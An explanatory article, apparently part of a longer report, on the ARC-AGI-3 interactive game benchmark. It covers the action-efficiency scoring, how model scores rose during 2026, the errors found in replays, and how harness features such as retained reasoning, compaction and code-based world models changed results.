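We can't fill in this table for a frontier model from ordinary ARC scores, because outsiders don't know which ideas and combinations the model has practised, though a researcher who controls the training can find out. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a puzzle generator to test small models on variations within a puzzle family, and sets aside the original ARC tasks to see whether the skill transfers.

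A developer could run a larger version with several copies of one reasoning model. Some copies would train on different numbers of ARC-like puzzles, from none to a million, and a control copy would use the same compute to train on mathematics and code. The puzzle training would leave out certain ideas, such as symmetry or counting. All the copies would attempt the same new puzzles with the same token budget. Some of these puzzles would use the missing ideas, and some would present practised rules in another form, such as strings of letters. People would attempt them too, so that the developer could compare familiar and unfamiliar puzzles that people find equally hard.

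Puzzle training would have taught the model only the practised families if it helped with nothing else, and something more general if it also helped with the missing ideas and the letter strings. If the control copy did nearly as well on ARC as the others, practice on similar puzzles could not be the main cause of the gains.

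## Interactive games with unstated rules

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version of the test consisting of 135 small video games. The player starts each game without knowing the rules, the goal or what the controls do. A static puzzle supplies all its evidence at the start, but in a game the player has to find the evidence by trying things and remember what it learned.

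### How the games work

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, the action can be one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. The game waits for each action, so the player can think for any length of time. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

Suppose that in a very small game, pressing a key moves the block B towards a wall:

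```
Before          After
. . B . . #     . . . . B #
```

The key might move the block two cells, or it might make the block slide until it hits something. In the toy puzzle, "keep the first colour" fitted every example, and the solver couldn't ask for another. In the game, the player can create a new example by pressing the key with the block somewhere else, but this uses up actions.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains that the designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practising on the public games would help less. They also required that a million steps of random play never beat any level after the first. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

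### Scoring by actions

The foundation scores action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the human testers who finished it. A player that finishes the level gets

level score = (human baseline / player's actions)²

Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. (A player can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the baseline.) Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, a player might do as follows:

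| Level | Human baseline | Player's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0% | 6 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the player scores 5.5 / 21, or 26%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. It considers this limit's effect negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model that has to stop also loses its chance at the later levels, which are worth more.

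A score of 100% is well above what an average person gets. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a player can search using reasoning and tool calls without lowering its score. With four keys, there are just over a million possible sequences of ten moves. Trying them all in the game would ruin the score, but a player that knew the rules could work through them in its reasoning or in a program.

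The foundation had good reason to penalise trial and error. In a preview contest in 2025, the winning entry scored 12.58% by training a small network to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up built a map of the states it had visited. Both explored as much as they could to find a win by chance.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best models scored below 1% on the semi-private games in March 2026, and one scored 100% in November. The table gives scores for two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own software features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

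| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores from October and November come from Faisal. ARC Prize lists a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. It was presumably the adapter, since the model scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

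Both the model and the harness made a large difference. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 had two months earlier. Switching GPT-6 Astra to the adapter added 37 points to its best score.

Models that did well on static puzzles could still do badly on the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on the games. Even in November, Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games. This gap is consistent with heavy practice on static grids. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, so a model that had learned a general skill for finding rules in grids could still fail at them.

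### What went wrong in 160 replays

The games record every move, so researchers can see where a model went wrong. ARC Prize examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private games. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

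The most common error was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and the key that dipped it by its sixth, but it never worked out that copying the picture required both.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves testing that idea.

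Models won some levels with a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, working from the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus kept clicking on targets until it ran out of chances. This is similar to "keep the first colour" on the toy puzzle, except that in a game the mistake shows up on the next level.

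Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory early, while GPT-5.5 considered many theories and settled on none. In a game based on mirror images, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirroring but went on comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Generating more ideas would not have helped, because it had already produced the right one and failed to select it.

GPT-5.5's case is less certain because its normal runs didn't reveal its reasoning. ARC Prize used a separate set-up that prompted the model to explain itself more, which may have changed how it played.

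### Two settings that tripled a score

Some of this indecision may have come from the harness. When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6's low scores, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Only its past actions and brief notes on them remained, so the model had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the limit allows about 42 frames. By a model's hundredth move, the harness had deleted the record of its first fifty.

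OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarised the conversation when it grew too long instead of deleting the start. GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. The weights were the same, so the improvement came from letting the model build on its earlier work.

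The result started an argument about fairness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but software built for the benchmark was not. He granted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but he could accept this if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores for both harnesses.

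### Writing the rules as a program

Other developers went further and gave models tools for writing and running code. These harnesses work much like the refinement loops for static puzzles, except that they use the record of past moves instead of worked examples.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema. For the sliding block, a model might first write this program:

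```python
def step(row, action):
    b = row.index("B")
    new = row.copy()
    if action == "right":
        new[b], new[b + 2] = ".", "B"
    return new
```

Schema runs such a program on every recorded move and compares its predictions with what happened. This one reproduces the first move, but it will fail as soon as the block slides one cell or three. The model then revises the rule and tests it again. Once the program matches the whole record, the model can use it to search for a winning plan without making moves in the real game. If the program is still wrong somewhere, the plan fails in the game and the model gets new evidence.

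Zeng and colleagues report about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6. The Claude version started with Opus 4.8, used the stronger Fable 5 to replay every game that scored below 80%, and kept the better result. Its score therefore includes second attempts, which a player new to a game would not get.

#### A searchable record

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach. Its harness writes every frame, action and result to a file, which the model searches with code. The harness doesn't require the model to write the rules as a program, although models often do.

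With at most 500 actions per game, PRO-LONG raised the average score of three models by 18 points over an ordinary coding agent without the log. The gain depended on how well the model could search the log, as these public-set scores for GPT-5.5 show.

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| The log, reading only | 23.1% |
| The log and text search | 27.2% |
| The log, text search and Python | 38.3% |
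| The log and all tools | 41.2% |

A complete log helped a model little if the model could only read through it. Fox and colleagues also deleted the model's own notes and programs after every call. This lowered the score by half a point when the model had the log and by 4 points when it didn't.

PRO-LONG helped most in games where the current picture doesn't contain enough information. In one of these, the player guides two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote the rules as a program, searched for routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. PRO-LONG also helped outside ARC, roughly doubling the progress of two models in NetHack, a long dungeon game, when they could keep the log from one attempt to the next.

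Taking the best of five runs on each game also raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.2% to 60.1%. The higher score measures coverage and doesn't count the actions taken in the other four runs.

#### Whether the program is necessary

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested how much these programs contribute. All the agents could run Python. Some had to keep only a written description of the game, while others also had to maintain a program of its rules, simplify it regularly and check it against the record. The table shows their scores on the public games. GPT-5.6 used a slightly newer version of the harness.

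| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6, extra high | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6, maximum | 96.0% | 98.8% |

The checked program always helped, but usually less than a better model or more effort did. In the tests with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it also used about two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price. Requiring a program without the simplifying and checking lowered GPT-5.5's score at both effort levels. Each agent played each game only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

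At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 finished all 183 public levels with only a written description, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. OpenAI had measured the same model at 13.3% on the same games with the official harness. Rodionov's agents had Python, different prompts and a limit of 1,500 actions per level, so several changes contributed to the difference, but none of them changed the weights. GPT-5.6 already had most of the ability to play these games, and the official harness kept it from using it.

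These are all public-set scores, which the foundation doesn't accept as evidence of progress. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several harnesses at 99% or more, all with self-reported scores. The foundation released a harness that wins every public game by replaying human moves. GPT-5.6 came out after the public games did, so it could have learned about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games from the agents, but a model might still recognise a game from the picture.

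The foundation also objected that custom harnesses may not work on games unlike those their designers have seen. In its early tests, a harness from the Duke group behind PRO-LONG raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. This objection doesn't apply to the provider adapter, because developers built its features for general use and it raised scores on hidden games.

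### The contest on small hardware

The 2026 ARC Prize contest had a separate track for interactive games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's system, which also did well on the static puzzles, scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran for nine hours on one graphics card and did no training on the test games.

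Tufa Labs had also led at the contest's midpoint in June, with an open 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better underlying models and to showing the model pictures of the board. The team's handmade tools lowered the score. But supplied tools don't always lower scores. In Rodionov's experiment, the agents with ready-made checking programs scored highest at every setting.

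Contest teams can design their software for these games, so the winning score isn't comparable with GPT-6.2's 70.3% in the standard harness. The score does show that playing the games well doesn't require a frontier company's computers, provided someone has already trained a suitable open model.

### More thinking or kept knowledge

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses. The table shows each score and the cost of the whole run.

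| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard harness but less than one point with the adapter. The model seems to need much less thinking on each move if it can keep what it has already worked out.

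Test-time compute still matters, since the model writes a reply on every turn even at the "none" effort setting. With the adapter, that setting cost about $426 per game, the most of any setting, while maximum effort cost about $315. Settings that cost less per move therefore did not cost less per game. Retained reasoning also comes from earlier computation, and keeping it saves the model from repeating that work. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total.

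The adapter's scores are also too close to 100% to show how much extra thinking could help. On harder games, effort might matter again even with a good memory.

Oddly, "none" scored twice as much as "low" in the standard column, possibly because a model with no private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness carries to the next turn. At low effort, the model may do a little reasoning in private and then lose it. If so, where a model writes its reasoning can matter more than how much it writes.

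With effort set to "none", there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's 61-point gain at that setting probably came from how it keeps and condenses the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize changed both features together, so the table can't separate their effects.

The theory of longer chains helps explain why memory matters so much. Preserving the reasoning between moves makes a whole game more like a single chain of thought, interrupted by new evidence, while discarding it after every move breaks that chain into many short ones.

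### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models learned to finish the games.

This is strong evidence that Astra did not rely on blind trial and error in the game. Random play almost never beats a level after the first, and a player that tried everything would need far more actions than a person. Astra must have worked out most of what it needed from a small number of moves.

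The action count doesn't show how much Astra searched between moves. Astra's visible notes describe the games in a shorthand that looks a bit like algebra. They record where objects are, what each control does and which steps to take in what order. ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, where it wrote search programs openly. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for moving patrols, and it checked their predictions against the real game. Astra may do something similar in its reasoning when it has no tools, but outsiders can't see that reasoning.

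Search of this kind explains short routes better than it explains how Astra learned the rules, because a search through a wrong model of the game produces plans that don't work. Astra could also have searched among possible rules, testing each one against the moves it had already seen. In that case, the difference between searching and reasoning is mostly a matter of definition. Researchers could measure how quickly Astra learns the rules, separately from how well it plans afterwards, by asking it to predict the next frame before every move and counting the moves until its predictions become reliable.

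The human baseline might also have been harder to beat if the testers had been given unlimited time and a reward for saving moves. They had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they finished, so they had a financial reason to save time but not moves. Models don't face that time pressure.

GPT-6, like Opus 5, came out after the public games did, so practice could also have contributed. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained it on similar games, though. The hidden games differ from the public ones by design, so practice would explain less here than it would for the static puzzles.

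### After the games

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards general intelligence but doesn't claim that Astra has reached it. The games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and fit a narrow format, while real problems are often messier and more open-ended. The foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's cheapest run cost about 25 times as much per game.

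The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just using known ones. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to discover the goal, but the game still shows when the player has won a level. A test of invention may have no such signal, which would make it harder for a model to find an answer by search.
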